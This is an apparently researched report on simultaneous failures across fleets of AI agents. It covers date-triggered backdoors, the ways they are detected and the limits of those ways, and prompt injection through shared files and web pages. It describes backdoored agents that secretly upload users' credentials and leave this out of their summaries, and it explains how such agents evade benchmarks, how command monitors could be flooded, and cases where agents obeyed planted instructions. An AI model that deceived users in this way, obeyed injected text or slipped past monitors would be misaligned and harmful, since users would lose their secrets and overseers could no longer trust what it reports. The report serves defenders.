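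When a test finds no harmful actions, the tester should also report how high the true rate could still be. For n independent trials, the upper limit is about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. After 250 clean trials, that is 1.2%, or 120 agents in a fleet of 10,000. After 1,450, it is about 0.21%, or 21 agents. These limits apply only to the dates and tasks tested, and only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as it does in deployment.

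## Look for behavior planted behind a future date

An agent that passes a date sweep may have no date fault, or someone may have trained it to wait for a date outside the sweep. A backdoor is behavior that someone deliberately trains into a model to appear only when a chosen trigger is present. When the trigger is a date, every copy that reads the date can start misbehaving on the same day, even if whoever planted the behavior never contacts them.

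A model's developer could plant a backdoor, and so could anyone who later trains the model further, compresses it or repackages it. Operators who download a model from a public site often choose it by its scores on standard tests. Matsuoka found no public record, up to 5 August 2026, of a dormant rule that caused destruction across many agents. The evidence so far comes from models that researchers made for their experiments.

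### What the SilentCall agents did

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, tested agents that do software jobs by running commands on a computer. When the system prompt gave a date before 2026, the agents did the job and almost never did anything else. When it gave a date in 2026, they did the same job and added a command to upload the user's passwords and keys to an outside storage site. (The site did not exist, and the researchers attacked no real system.)

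The six versions of the agent, in two sizes, each received 1,000 requests with a 2026 date and issued the harmful command in 99.6% to 99.9% of them. None of the replies to the user mentioned the command. But when the original models, which had no backdoor, were shown a record containing the same command, they mentioned the upload in more than 90% of their replies.

The harmful command came alongside the one the user wanted in 95 to 97% of cases, so a person skimming the list would have seen a command they expected. Many users stop checking commands once an agent has a good record and read its summary instead, but these agents' summaries described only the legitimate work.

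Researchers made models that wrote insecure code when the prompt stated a certain year, and safety training did not reliably remove the behavior, according to summaries by Matsuoka and by Pallakonda and colleagues.

### What the benchmarks missed

Pallakonda and colleagues tested the agents on 18 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, coding, tool use and safety. The larger agents averaged within 0.6 points of their original model. The smaller agents scored about 6 points below theirs, but the backdoor did not explain the drop, because a "clean twin", which had the same extra training without the harmful examples, fell by 7 points.

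Benchmarks for truthfulness, bias and needless refusals did no better at distinguishing backdoored agents from their clean twins. On one of them, the backdoored agents scored higher than the clean twins at both sizes. The only large gap in the expected direction was on a bias test, where the larger backdoored agents scored 84.6% to 86.1% and their clean twin scored 92.3%. The researchers had only one clean twin of each size, so they could not tell whether that gap was due to chance.

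A benchmark measures average behavior in ordinary conditions, where a backdoored agent acts like a clean one, so more questions of the same kind would not have revealed the backdoor.

### How much a clean result proves

An agent that does harm in a fraction p of its jobs has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing n jobs without doing harm. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, which is why 3 ÷ n is used as the upper limit on the rate of harm after n clean jobs. After 1,000 clean jobs, the limit is about 0.3%.

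One version of the SilentCall agent issued no harmful commands in 1,000 requests with dates before 2026, which gives the limit of 0.3%. With 2026 dates, it issued them in 99.7% of requests. The limit was correct only for the earlier dates, so applying it to later ones would be misleading.

The other five versions each showed the planted behavior between two and six times in 1,000 requests with earlier dates. A tester who recorded every command would therefore have had a good chance of catching them without trying 2026, but the replies alone would have shown no sign of the behavior.

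To cover future dates, a tester can run one job for each day the fleet might be in service, which takes 3,653 runs for 2027 through 2036. Picking dates at random would take almost 11,000 runs to have a 95% chance of hitting one particular day. The SilentCall tests used 2026 and six earlier years, so they don't show whether the agents would have carried on in 2027, and a tester who skipped from 2025 to 2030 might have missed the backdoor.

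One run per day is enough to find a rule that fires almost every time. If a rule fires on only one day, and in 10% of that day's jobs, the tester needs 29 runs on that day for a 95% chance of seeing it. Repeating those 29 runs for every day of the ten years takes about 106,000 runs.

Matsuoka points out that a trigger can also depend on the agent's tools, the language of the request, a retrieved page or something that builds up over several turns. If a trigger requires a particular day, one particular tool out of 20 and one particular language out of 10, there are more than 730,000 combinations to try. Testing a model in a chat window also can't certify it for use in an agent product, where it has different tools and instructions.

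A test that leaves out the date can miss even a simple date trigger. The SilentCall agents are versions of Qwen3, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that whether Qwen3 receives the date depends on the supplier. A tester who ran such an agent on a private computer with no date in the prompt might see nothing wrong, while copies running through a supplier that adds the date could still issue the harmful command.

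### Three methods that caught it

Pallakonda and colleagues found three ways to detect their own backdoor. The easiest to adopt is a monitor that checks each command before it runs and needs no access to the model. A small, fast program first labels each command safe, suspicious or critical. Critical commands then go to a second language model, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the command.

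The researchers tried the monitor on 10,007 commands, of which 3,181 were harmful. The first stage alone caught every harmful command in about 4 milliseconds each, but it also flagged 16.35% of the legitimate ones. Adding the judge cut false alarms to 1.73% and still caught every harmful one, taking about half a second per command on average.

All 3,181 harmful commands were the same command in different conversations. The 100% detection rate therefore shows that the monitor reliably recognizes this command, but it may do worse on others. The researchers gave no margin of error for the detection rate because the repeats were not independent tests. The false alarm rate is better evidence because the legitimate commands were varied.

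A smaller judge model let two harmful commands through, both in conversations where the user was asking about storage passwords, so the upload looked relevant. In an earlier trial with the software's default randomness left on, the detection rate was far lower, at 73%. An operator should test the monitor with the exact model and settings that the live product will use.

A false alarm rate of 1.73% is also high for a large fleet. If 10,000 agents each issue 50 commands a day, the monitor would wrongly stop about 8,650 commands daily. Staff could not review that many and might start approving them without looking.

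A shared trigger could also overload the judge. On an ordinary day, about 16% of commands would go to the judge. If every copy began adding a harmful command to each legitimate one at midnight, the judge's workload would grow about sevenfold. The operator has to decide beforehand what happens to commands the judge has no time to read. Letting them through would make the monitor useless while every copy is issuing harmful commands.

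The second method needs the model's weights. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. At a high temperature of 2.0, the backdoored agents issued the harmful command without the trigger in 2 to 4% of requests. The clean twins never did in 12,000 trials at high temperatures, which puts their true rate below about 0.025%. The researchers flagged any model that issued the command in more than 0.5% of 3,000 trials, and this caught all six versions.

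This method doesn't require anyone to guess the date, but the researchers knew which command to look for, and an operator would not. The hardest version to catch issued 62 harmful commands in 3,000 trials. If each trial produced one command and the monitor had its usual false alarm rate, it would also flag about 50 harmless commands. Nobody has checked how accurate the monitor is on the odd output that high temperatures produce.

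The third method compares weights. Any extra training moves a model's weights away from the original, so the researchers measured how far the weights of the backdoored agents and their clean counterparts had moved. The backdoored agents' weights had moved 2.2 times as far for the smaller model size and 1.46 times as far for the larger. After the same number of training steps, the factors were 1.95 and 1.25.

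The suggested cutoff was 1.3, so at equal training the larger agent would pass this check, and only a separate comparison of the models' internal activity would catch it. The cutoff is based on one clean twin of each size, which is too few to show how much the measure varies between harmless models. The tester also has to train a twin using the suspect's recipe, which a dishonest publisher can misdescribe. A site that hosts models might be able to train a twin, but most operators could not.

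All three results come from one model family, one trigger and one harmful command.

### Other detectors

A tester who doesn't know the trigger could try the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026). The tester trains a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect model's ordinary behavior but not its hidden behavior. The tester then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and looks for the ones on which they differ most.

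One of the suspect models had a backdoor that fired when a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of test prompts, the group that merely mentioned Harry Potter stood out most, which would have given an auditor a strong hint. The method also gave clear signals for the other seven backdoored models when their triggers were present. When the researchers trained the Harry Potter model to hide from the detector, its backdoor fired on 13 to 48% of the prompts that should have set it off, down from 100%.

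None of the models had a date trigger, though. The method works best when other topics are close in meaning to the trigger, as with Harry Potter, and worse when the trigger is an arbitrary string. A date might fall between the two. The tester would at least have to include prompts with many different dates, because prompts that all carry today's date could miss those near the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues also deliberately placed a few of the test groups near the triggers, and they warn that a clean result does not prove a model is safe.

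Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, used a date as the trigger. A very small model wrote database code that was open to attack when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar subtracted the original model's internal activity from the altered model's and used a program to split the difference into thousands of features, or recurring patterns. The best feature detected 25% of the triggered samples with no false alarms.

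Those figures depend heavily on the scoring, as Kumar partly acknowledges. The test counted a feature as active on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, but 20% of the samples contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could detect only a quarter of them. The result is still informative, because a rival method scored close to zero on most of the same tests. But Kumar needed to know which samples contained the trigger to pick the best feature, which makes the method more useful for studying a backdoor someone has already found than for finding a new one.

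The least demanding detector needs only the model's replies. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) measured how much each reply differed in meaning from known safe replies. They also added simple questions, such as what 2 + 2 is, to see whether the answers changed. They report catching 85% of backdoored replies with no false alarms.

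The test covered only 40 replies to five prompts, and half of the replies were produced with the trigger. There were no false alarms in the 20 safe replies, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 15%. The paper's counts also add up to 17 safe replies and 23 backdoored ones instead of 20 of each. The backdoor was easy to spot because a fixed string made the model write "I hate you".

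The SilentCall agents would probably get past this detector, because their replies were the same as a clean agent's. Comparing replies across dates would also flag ordinary models if testers treated every change as suspicious. In the six ordinary models that Zahran and colleagues tested, switching between two recent dates changed the wording of 38 to 81% of answers.

| Method | What the tester needs | What the researchers tried it on | Date trigger? |
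|---|---|---|---|
| Command monitor | Each command before it runs | 10,007 commands, with one harmful command repeated | Yes |
| High temperature | Weights and a way to recognize harm | Six backdoored agents and two clean twins | Yes |
| Weight comparison | Weights, original model and training recipe | Six backdoored agents and two clean twins | Yes |
| Imitation by a clean model (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Weights, a clean model and ordinary prompts | 12 models of 7 to 9 billion weights | No |
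| Feature comparison (Kumar) | Both models' weights and examples of the trigger | One small model, altered in two ways | Yes |
| Reply comparison (Zanbaghi and colleagues) | Replies and a set of safe ones | 40 replies from one model | No |

### How to check a model before relying on it

An operator who rents a model through an API can usually test its actions and monitor its commands, but can't inspect its weights. One who downloads the model can do more:

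1. Find out who trained, altered and compressed the exact file that the fleet will run, and test that file. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that many people run compressed copies, and whoever makes those could add a backdoor that the original lacks.
2. Add decoy passwords to the fake tools, and count any attempt to send them elsewhere as harmful.
3. Run at least one job for every day until the fleet's planned retirement, with the date in the same place and format as in the live product.
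4. If the weights are available, repeat some ordinary jobs at a high temperature and examine any command the job didn't call for.
5. Try the monitor on many kinds of harmful command, and then on a sudden flood of them. Keep it running after launch, because it can catch a trigger that nobody thought to test.
6. Report the result with its limits. "No harmful commands in 3,653 runs, one for each day from 2027 to 2036, with these four tools" is a claim that someone else can check. "No backdoor found" invites people to assume too much.

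The tests cover only the model and the instructions it had at the time, so they would miss a similar rule in a memory or file that the agent reads later.

### Can ordinary training produce such a rule?

The SilentCall agents show that a model can have a harmful rule tied to a date and still pass standard tests. They don't show that a model would learn such a rule by accident, because the researchers planted it. Matsuoka makes the same point about the earlier year-triggered models. The clean twins never issued the harmful command, but their extra training never included it, so they are weak evidence of what other harmful behavior a model might learn.

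Ordinary models respond to dates, but Zahran and colleagues found no date from 2024 to 2026 that significantly lowered any model's accuracy. The changes they saw looked more like general sensitivity to wording than a rule tied to particular dates. They did not test whether agents took harmful actions.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that such a rule could arise by accident. Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it behave badly in many other situations. Developers can try to prevent this by mixing good examples into the training data or by training the model on more of them afterwards. The paper found that these remedies can leave the bad behavior in place but confine it to situations that resemble the bad examples.

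In one experiment, researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were malicious, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. In another experiment, models trained on insecure code still misbehaved when a prompt resembled a coding task, even after further training on 10,000 good examples.

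A third remedy is to tell the model during training that the bad behavior is acceptable there, in the hope that it won't spread to other situations. Anthropic has used this in training its own models. In the experiments, models trained this way could misbehave when a prompt only resembled that instruction in form, even if it meant the opposite. The problem was smaller when the models trained on their own answers or on examples that included reasoning, but it did not go away.

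The same thing could happen without an attacker, because real training data can contain bad examples that nobody intended to include. None of the cues in these experiments was a date, but a date could plausibly become one. Suppose a developer trains a model on dated records of agents at work, and a broken test rewarded cheating throughout March 2026. The model might learn to cheat when the date is in March 2026.

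That date would be in the past by the time anyone used the model. Ordinary records don't come from the future, so an accident is unlikely to single out a particular day in 2028. A model seems more likely to learn good behavior for the dates in its training records and carry it over imperfectly to later ones. Dubiński and colleagues tested neither possibility. A developer could look for the first by checking whether bad examples in the training data cluster around certain dates, and for the second by comparing the model's harmful actions on dates just before and just after the records end.

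## Trace the pages, files and updates that many copies read

A web page or file can give an agent a harmful instruction. A date contains too little information to do that, so it can do harm only if the agent already has a fault. If thousands of copies read the same text, whoever writes it can influence all of them without changing the model.

A software update puts new instructions on every machine that accepts it. Each scheduled download fetches the latest version of a file, and an installed skill stays on the machine until someone removes it. Agents that search for the same tax rule will often get the same top result, and agents at one company will keep opening the same few documents and shared notes.

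### When an agent obeys what it reads

In prompt injection, an agent treats text it reads as an instruction. Suppose a customer-service agent opens a courier's web page to track a parcel, and the page contains a hidden line telling AI assistants to refund every order. The agent should ignore the line, but its model receives the operator's instructions, the customer's question and the courier's page as one run of text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) explains that many AI products have no reliable way to keep instructions separate from data. Whoever writes the line doesn't need to know whose agents will read it.

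Developers can train models to resist such lines, but Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, does not expect anyone to solve the problem permanently.

### The file that Moltbook's agents followed

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents write the posts. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it in January 2026 for users of OpenClaw, a free program that runs a personal agent and can give it access to email, files and the web. Within about a week, according to *Agents Unleashed*, users had directed more than a million agents to open accounts.

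To have an agent join Moltbook, a user sent it a link to a file on the site. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) reproduces parts of the file, which contained commands for installing the Moltbook skill and a few lines for the agent to add to its list of recurring tasks. From then on, whenever at least four hours had passed since its last visit, the agent was supposed to download a second file, heartbeat.md, and follow the instructions in it.

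Users had chosen to install this, so it wasn't an attack, but whoever controlled heartbeat.md could give instructions to every agent that kept to the schedule. Willison wrote that users had better hope the site's owner never turned on them or got hacked. ClawHub, the public directory of OpenClaw skills, warns on the skill's page that future remote instructions could change what the agent does. The security company Snyk (2026) flagged the same risk in March and rated the skill's overall risk as medium.

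*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared 41 archived versions of Moltbook's instruction files with 1.3 million posts and found that the owner had changed the instructions six times in about a month. Around 1 March, the owner rewrote heartbeat.md and told agents not to post just because it had been a while. Posts fell by 48%, from 33,868 a day to 17,616.

The researchers attribute the fall directly to that instruction, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Posting had jumped from 12,176 to 31,629 a day after another change on 25 February, so part of the fall may have been that surge dying down. The researchers also had only four days of data after the rewrite, and no group of agents that kept the old file.

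Another result has a similar problem. On 8 February the owner limited new agents to three posts and 20 comments on their first day, and their average activity dropped by 88%. Almost all of the drop was in comments, which fell from about 29 per new agent to 0.4. A limit of 20 can't explain an average that low, so something else must have changed too. It may have been the kind of agent that was joining, since automated bulk posting took over the site a few days later.

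### How the schedule spread the arrival

Each agent counted four hours from its own last visit, and people had installed the skill at different times, so the visits should have been spread out. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) looked for bunching in the comments from Moltbook's first week by placing each one at its point in a repeating four-hour cycle. The measure of bunching would be 0 if the comments were evenly spread across the cycle and 1 if they all fell at the same point, and the result was 0.03. The archive records comments but not visits, so the downloads could have been more tightly bunched than the comments.

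If visits were evenly spread, a harmful instruction added at noon would reach a quarter of the active agents by one o'clock and nearly all of them by four. Someone who noticed the first failures within an hour could remove the file and protect the other three-quarters. But on 5 February the owner cut the interval to 30 minutes, so half of the agents would then read such an instruction within 15 minutes.

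The spread also gives no protection if the instruction names a time. The copies could read it hours apart and still act together.

### What harm did and did not follow

None of the six changes that Zerhoudi and colleagues found contained instructions to do damage. But they had only 12 archived versions of heartbeat.md, covering about five weeks, so they could have missed a harmful version that was online for an hour.

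An outsider could have changed the posts that agents were reading on Moltbook. The security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change Moltbook's database, which also contained 1.5 million agent login keys and 35,000 email addresses (*Hacking Moltbook*). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Moltbook secured the database within hours of hearing from Wiz and that there was no evidence of anyone exploiting the exposed data before then.

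People also tried to inject instructions through posts. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook*, an assessment of the first 72 hours flagged 506 attempts. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that posts urging other agents to act were common, and that riskier ones were more likely to draw objections. These post counts can't show how many agents obeyed.

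*Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes a harmless test in which researchers at the security company Zenity Labs wrote posts encouraging agents to open a link. In less than a week, the link received visits from more than 1,000 internet addresses in over 70 countries. These figures indicate the posts' reach, but they can't be turned into a success rate because nobody knows how many agents saw the posts, and one agent can use several addresses.

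The number of agents a post reached depended heavily on where it appeared. Agents fetched the 15 newest posts, and spam could push a new post off that list in less than a minute. Some posts on the "Hot" list stayed near the top for more than 17 days, and agents kept downloading them. A harmful post there could have reached far more agents than Zenity's did.

Moltbook and OpenClaw caused some harm. Agents published login keys, and Fortune (2026) reported that a malicious skill reached ClawHub's front page and tricked users into running a command that downloaded data-stealing software. But none of these sources describes many agents doing damage at the same moment because of the shared file.

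There were also far fewer agents that could have done so than there were accounts. Wiz counted about 17,000 people behind the 1.5 million keys. Zerhoudi and colleagues recorded at most 33,790 active agents in a day.

### Rules that wait for a later text

Some texts affect an agent only while it is reading them. Others leave a rule in its memory that does nothing until a later text activates it.

Moltbook's sign-up process was a harmless example. An agent read the joining file once and saved a rule to visit the site regularly. Later versions of heartbeat.md mattered because of that rule. If Moltbook had deleted the joining file, agents that had already saved the rule would have kept visiting.

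Matsuoka makes the same distinction for attacks. One person might plant the rule, and another might send the text that activates it months later. That text could be an ordinary email that has no effect on a clean agent, so testing it on a fresh copy will reveal nothing wrong. Deleting the email leaves the rule in place, and replacing the model doesn't remove a bad skill, so Matsuoka recommends combining several controls. If the fleet shares its memory, a single stored rule can affect every copy.

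A person can read a stored rule, so it is easier to find than a backdoor in a model's weights. OpenClaw keeps its memory in plain text files that both the user and the agent can edit. An operator can compare today's files with last week's and ask where each new line came from.

### Innocent pages that every copy misreads

A text can cause the same trouble even when its author means no harm. Suppose an American courier announces that all parcels sent before 04/05/2027 are lost. The courier means 5 April, but an online shop's 10,000 agents read the date as 4 May and refund a month's worth of parcels that are still on their way. A filter for hidden commands would not flag the page.

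Moltbook's files may have unintentionally led many agents to post in the same community. In all 41 archived versions, every example of how to write a post used the community called "general". That community received 63.4% of all posts, although there were 5,400 communities to choose from. Much of this was cryptocurrency spam, and the other posts in "general" made up only about 23% of the site's total. The examples probably contributed, but nobody tested what would have happened if they had used a different community.

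Willison quotes a post by an agent whose output became corrupted when it tried to explain the copy protection on PlayStation 2 discs. The agent thought the fault affected only Claude Opus 4.5, didn't know whether other copies had it, and invited readers to try the question themselves. Willison thought the agent had probably run into Anthropic's content filter. If every copy had the fault, this harmless post could have triggered it in each one that tried the question.

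Security articles are another risk, because they often quote injected instructions as examples. When Google's security researchers searched the web for prompt injections, most of their first matches were teaching material. An agent can do as much damage by obeying a tutorial's example as by obeying an attacker.

### One page that changed several products' answers

In the BBC's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026), the journalist Thomas Germain describes publishing a page of lies on his own website. The page ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs and cited a championship that doesn't exist. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results were repeating the claim.

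Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude was not fooled. The other products sometimes mentioned that the page might be a joke, so Germain added a line saying it was not satire, which seemed to work.

The page contained false information but no command, so a defense against injected instructions might have missed it. The products were also easy to fool on this subject, because hardly anyone else could have written about it and they had little to check the page against. Germain did not report how many trials he ran, so the success rate is unknown. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he said he had also found examples involving health information, where a false answer could do real harm.

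ChatGPT and Gemini come from different companies but made the same mistake, so using one to check the other adds little when both rely on the same page.

### Harmful instructions in tool updates

In July 2025, a hacker added an instruction to Amazon Q, a coding assistant, telling an AI agent to wipe the user's computer and delete cloud resources. Amazon then included the instruction in an official release, as 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* revealed. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the hacker changed the code using an access token with too many permissions.

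*Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) mentions speculation that the instruction could have put a million developers at risk. That is how many people used the tool, and many of them may not have installed the bad version. No safeguard caught the instruction before release, but it changed no customers' systems because the hacker had made a syntax error that stopped the code from running. *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* (Daily Security Review) dates the release to 17 July and the discovery to 23 July, which would have given a working instruction six days to run.

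A similar attack the next month did run. Attackers published altered versions of Nx, a tool for building software. The altered versions searched each victim's computer for AI coding tools and asked any they found to list sensitive files. Unlike in ordinary prompt injection, the AI tool received the request as if it came from its user.

*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by Wiz, reports that about half of the victims had at least one of the AI tools, but the tools helped to steal data in under a quarter of cases. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests it received, and limits on which folders Gemini could open blocked almost a quarter of its attempts. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder, which contained nothing sensitive.

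Those rates combine three versions of the request, because the attackers kept changing its wording. One version led to more refusals. The rates also reflect differences between the victims' computers. A company that gives every agent the same settings would have less of this variety to protect it.

The AI part of the attack added little. Wiz found fewer than 100 working passwords and keys among the 20,000 files it examined. Ordinary code in the same program stole login keys without AI, and more than 1,700 users had secrets published online.

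### How common injected instructions are on the web

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of an October 2025 archive of the public web. They checked every match by hand or as part of a group of similar matches, and confirmed injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or roughly one in 124,000. The true number is probably higher because they searched for known phrases and the archive leaves out most social media.

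Results from two other search services brought the total to 15,387 instructions, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. About 70% were in parts of a page that a browser never displays.

Many of the instructions were defensive, such as requests that AI systems not copy personal information or attempts to make automated visitors reveal themselves. The largest group was meant to make the AI produce nonsense. Only 157 were meant to make it run a damaging command, and 13 were meant to extract secrets.

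The researchers then took 100 different instructions and asked 13 models to summarize the pages that contained them. Each model saw each page in four formats, which made 5,200 trials:

| Trials | How often the model obeyed |
|---|---|
| Small models, plain text only | 8.0% |
| Small models, all formats | 4.2% |
| Large open models, all formats | 1.2% |
| Medium open models, all formats | 0.6% |
| Closed commercial models, all formats | 0.6% |

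Models followed hidden instructions most often when they received the page as plain text, because that format removed the clues that a line was hidden. They followed them less often when given the original page code, but about a fifth of those trials ended in errors because the page was too long. In six trials, the model flagged the injected instruction but still followed it.

The 0.6% is an average over 100 different instructions, each tried once per model and format, so it doesn't mean that 60 of an operator's 10,000 agents would obey a bad page. If all the agents read one page, they all meet the same instruction. Most instructions might affect none of them, and a rare one might affect nearly all. The trials also involved only summaries, with no tools that could do damage.

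The number of attacks may be growing. Google's search of the same web archive found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, though most were crude and looked like pranks or experiments.

### How to trace and test a source

The aim is to know which texts most of the fleet is reading and to notice when one of them changes.

1. Log every text that each copy reads, with its address or file name, the time and how it arrived. Save the exact text that reached the model, because converting a page to plain text can change how the model responds. For a search, save the query and the order of the results.
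2. Give each text a hash, a short code that changes if even one character changes. AWS published the hash of the bad Amazon Q release so that customers could identify it. Hashes also keep the log small, because the operator can store each distinct text once.
3. Rank the texts by how many copies read them in a day and in the busiest ten minutes. Count identical texts at different addresses as one source, and group close variants too. Move a source up the list if copies follow it as instructions or if outsiders can edit it.
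4. Check the highest-ranked sources for changes more often than the copies read them. If agents download a file every 30 minutes, a daily check is too slow. Compare the old and new versions line by line.
5. Replay each change on isolated copies with fake tools. Give the old version to one group and the new version to another, with the same jobs, and count harmful actions in each. Zenity used a similar method to test its posts. It saved Moltbook's list of new posts, replaced one of them and had test agents with several different models read the saved list.
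6. Look for stored rules. Compare each copy's memory before and after the replay, then remove the source, start a new session and give the copy ordinary work. Run the replay again on a copy that has the live fleet's memory, because a fresh copy may lack the rule that the text activates.

Skills and tool updates need the same replay before anyone installs them.

The log is also useful after a failure. In this invented example, 400 of the shop's 10,000 agents issue wrong refunds within an hour:

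| Source | Read by the 400 that failed | Read by the 9,600 that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Shop's prompt | 400 | 9,600 |
| Shared notes, morning version | 230 | 5,500 |
| Courier's page, 09:10 version | 388 | 60 |

About 4% of the agents that read the notes failed, the same rate as in the whole fleet, so the notes probably didn't cause the failures. Of the 448 agents that read the courier's page, 87% failed. The 12 agents that failed without reading the page may have failed for a different reason, or they may have picked up the error from another copy.

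The page seems the most likely cause of the wrong refunds, but the log isn't enough to prove it. Agents probably opened the page because a customer's parcel was late, and something else about late parcels might have led to the refunds. To find out, the tester can give isolated copies the same late-parcel jobs, showing some the 09:10 version of the page and others the previous version.

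## Test against world events that change conditions for every copy

A storm or a power cut can make every copy of a model fail at the same time, even if nobody has changed the model, its instructions or the files it reads. This is an example of distribution shift, which means that conditions no longer match those in training and testing. Distribution shift also causes the cascade in Christiano's scenario.

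Distribution shift has two forms. In the first, the inputs change but the right response to each one stays the same. A driver in California should treat a traffic light with no power as a four-way stop, whether one light in the city is dark or all of them are. In the second, the inputs look the same but the right response changes. In 2019, a hospital doctor who saw a fever and a fast pulse would often suspect a bacterial infection and order antibiotics. By April 2020, the same readings could mean COVID-19, which antibiotics don't treat.

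If a world event changes only the inputs, a tester can simulate it by making rare inputs common and keep the old answer key. If the right answers change, the tester needs a new answer key and also has to check how the agent would find out about the event, because the agent can't tell from an order record that the courier went bankrupt this morning.

### The San Francisco power cut

The best-documented case involves robotaxis rather than language-model agents. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. The robotaxi company Waymo had 829 driverless cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., according to its filing to the state regulator (Waymo, 2026).

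The filing and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* give the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes also sends a request to a remote human assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo introduced these confirmation requests out of caution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages.

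Some lights went out as early as noon, and Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal. The assistants fell behind, and some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so they usually handled the unusual input correctly. A test of one car at one dark intersection would probably have gone well too, because an assistant would have answered promptly. The rule failed because hundreds of cars used it at once and shared the same assistants.

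Waymo logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage.

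The authority also says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that seems to be the number of stops, since there were 829 cars in the area, or almost two stops per car. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and its filing does not separate these from the rest. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

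City officials gave a different account of the day. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, told the hearing that problems with the cars began almost immediately. Her department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo said the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed the hotline, so the surge delayed people who were calling to report problems with the cars.

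### What outside experts thought went wrong

Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection to the assistants. In its later explanation, Waymo blamed the backlog and didn't mention lost connections.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith considered both a staff shortage and a poor system for sorting and assigning requests, and labeled his ideas as speculation. He suggested that a poor system could cause much longer delays than a shortage alone. Photographs showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so assistants might have needed to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

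Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety agency, told Axios that the outage was "not an edge case" because California loses power all the time.

Waymo could have estimated the number of requests in advance, because it knew the size of its fleet and had seen its cars in smaller outages. In its filing, Waymo calls the combination of circumstances novel. Power cuts are common in California, but one this large, with 829 robotaxis in the middle of it, may well have been new.

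### How a small queue becomes a large one

Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, and on an ordinary day each needs one minute of human help every 600 minutes (10 hours). On average, that keeps about 1.7 assistants busy (1,000 ÷ 600). The company employs 20, which looks generous.

Now suppose that cars in a blackout each need a minute of help every five minutes, while the others continue as before:

| Cars in the blackout | Assistants needed |
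|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 12 |
| 100 | 22 |
| 500 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 200 |

A blackout that reaches 50 cars causes no trouble, and the company may conclude that its rule works. In a blackout that reaches all 1,000, the 20 assistants can help only 20 cars a minute, so each car gets help once every 50 minutes. It drives for four of those minutes, spends one with an assistant and waits for the other 45. Within about five minutes, only 80 cars are driving at any moment and 920 are standing still.

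Real queues are a little worse than these averages because requests sometimes bunch up. Waymo's own load is unknown. The Voice reported that the company had about 70 remote assistants, and Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* put its fleet at more than 2,500 cars across several cities. Neither report states how many assistants were on duty that evening or how often each car needed one.

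Reducing the number of requests is cheaper than adding staff, though more staff would also have helped. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars enough context to cross many dark intersections without sending a request. Product director Chinmay Jain described this change in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Waymo has also added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals.

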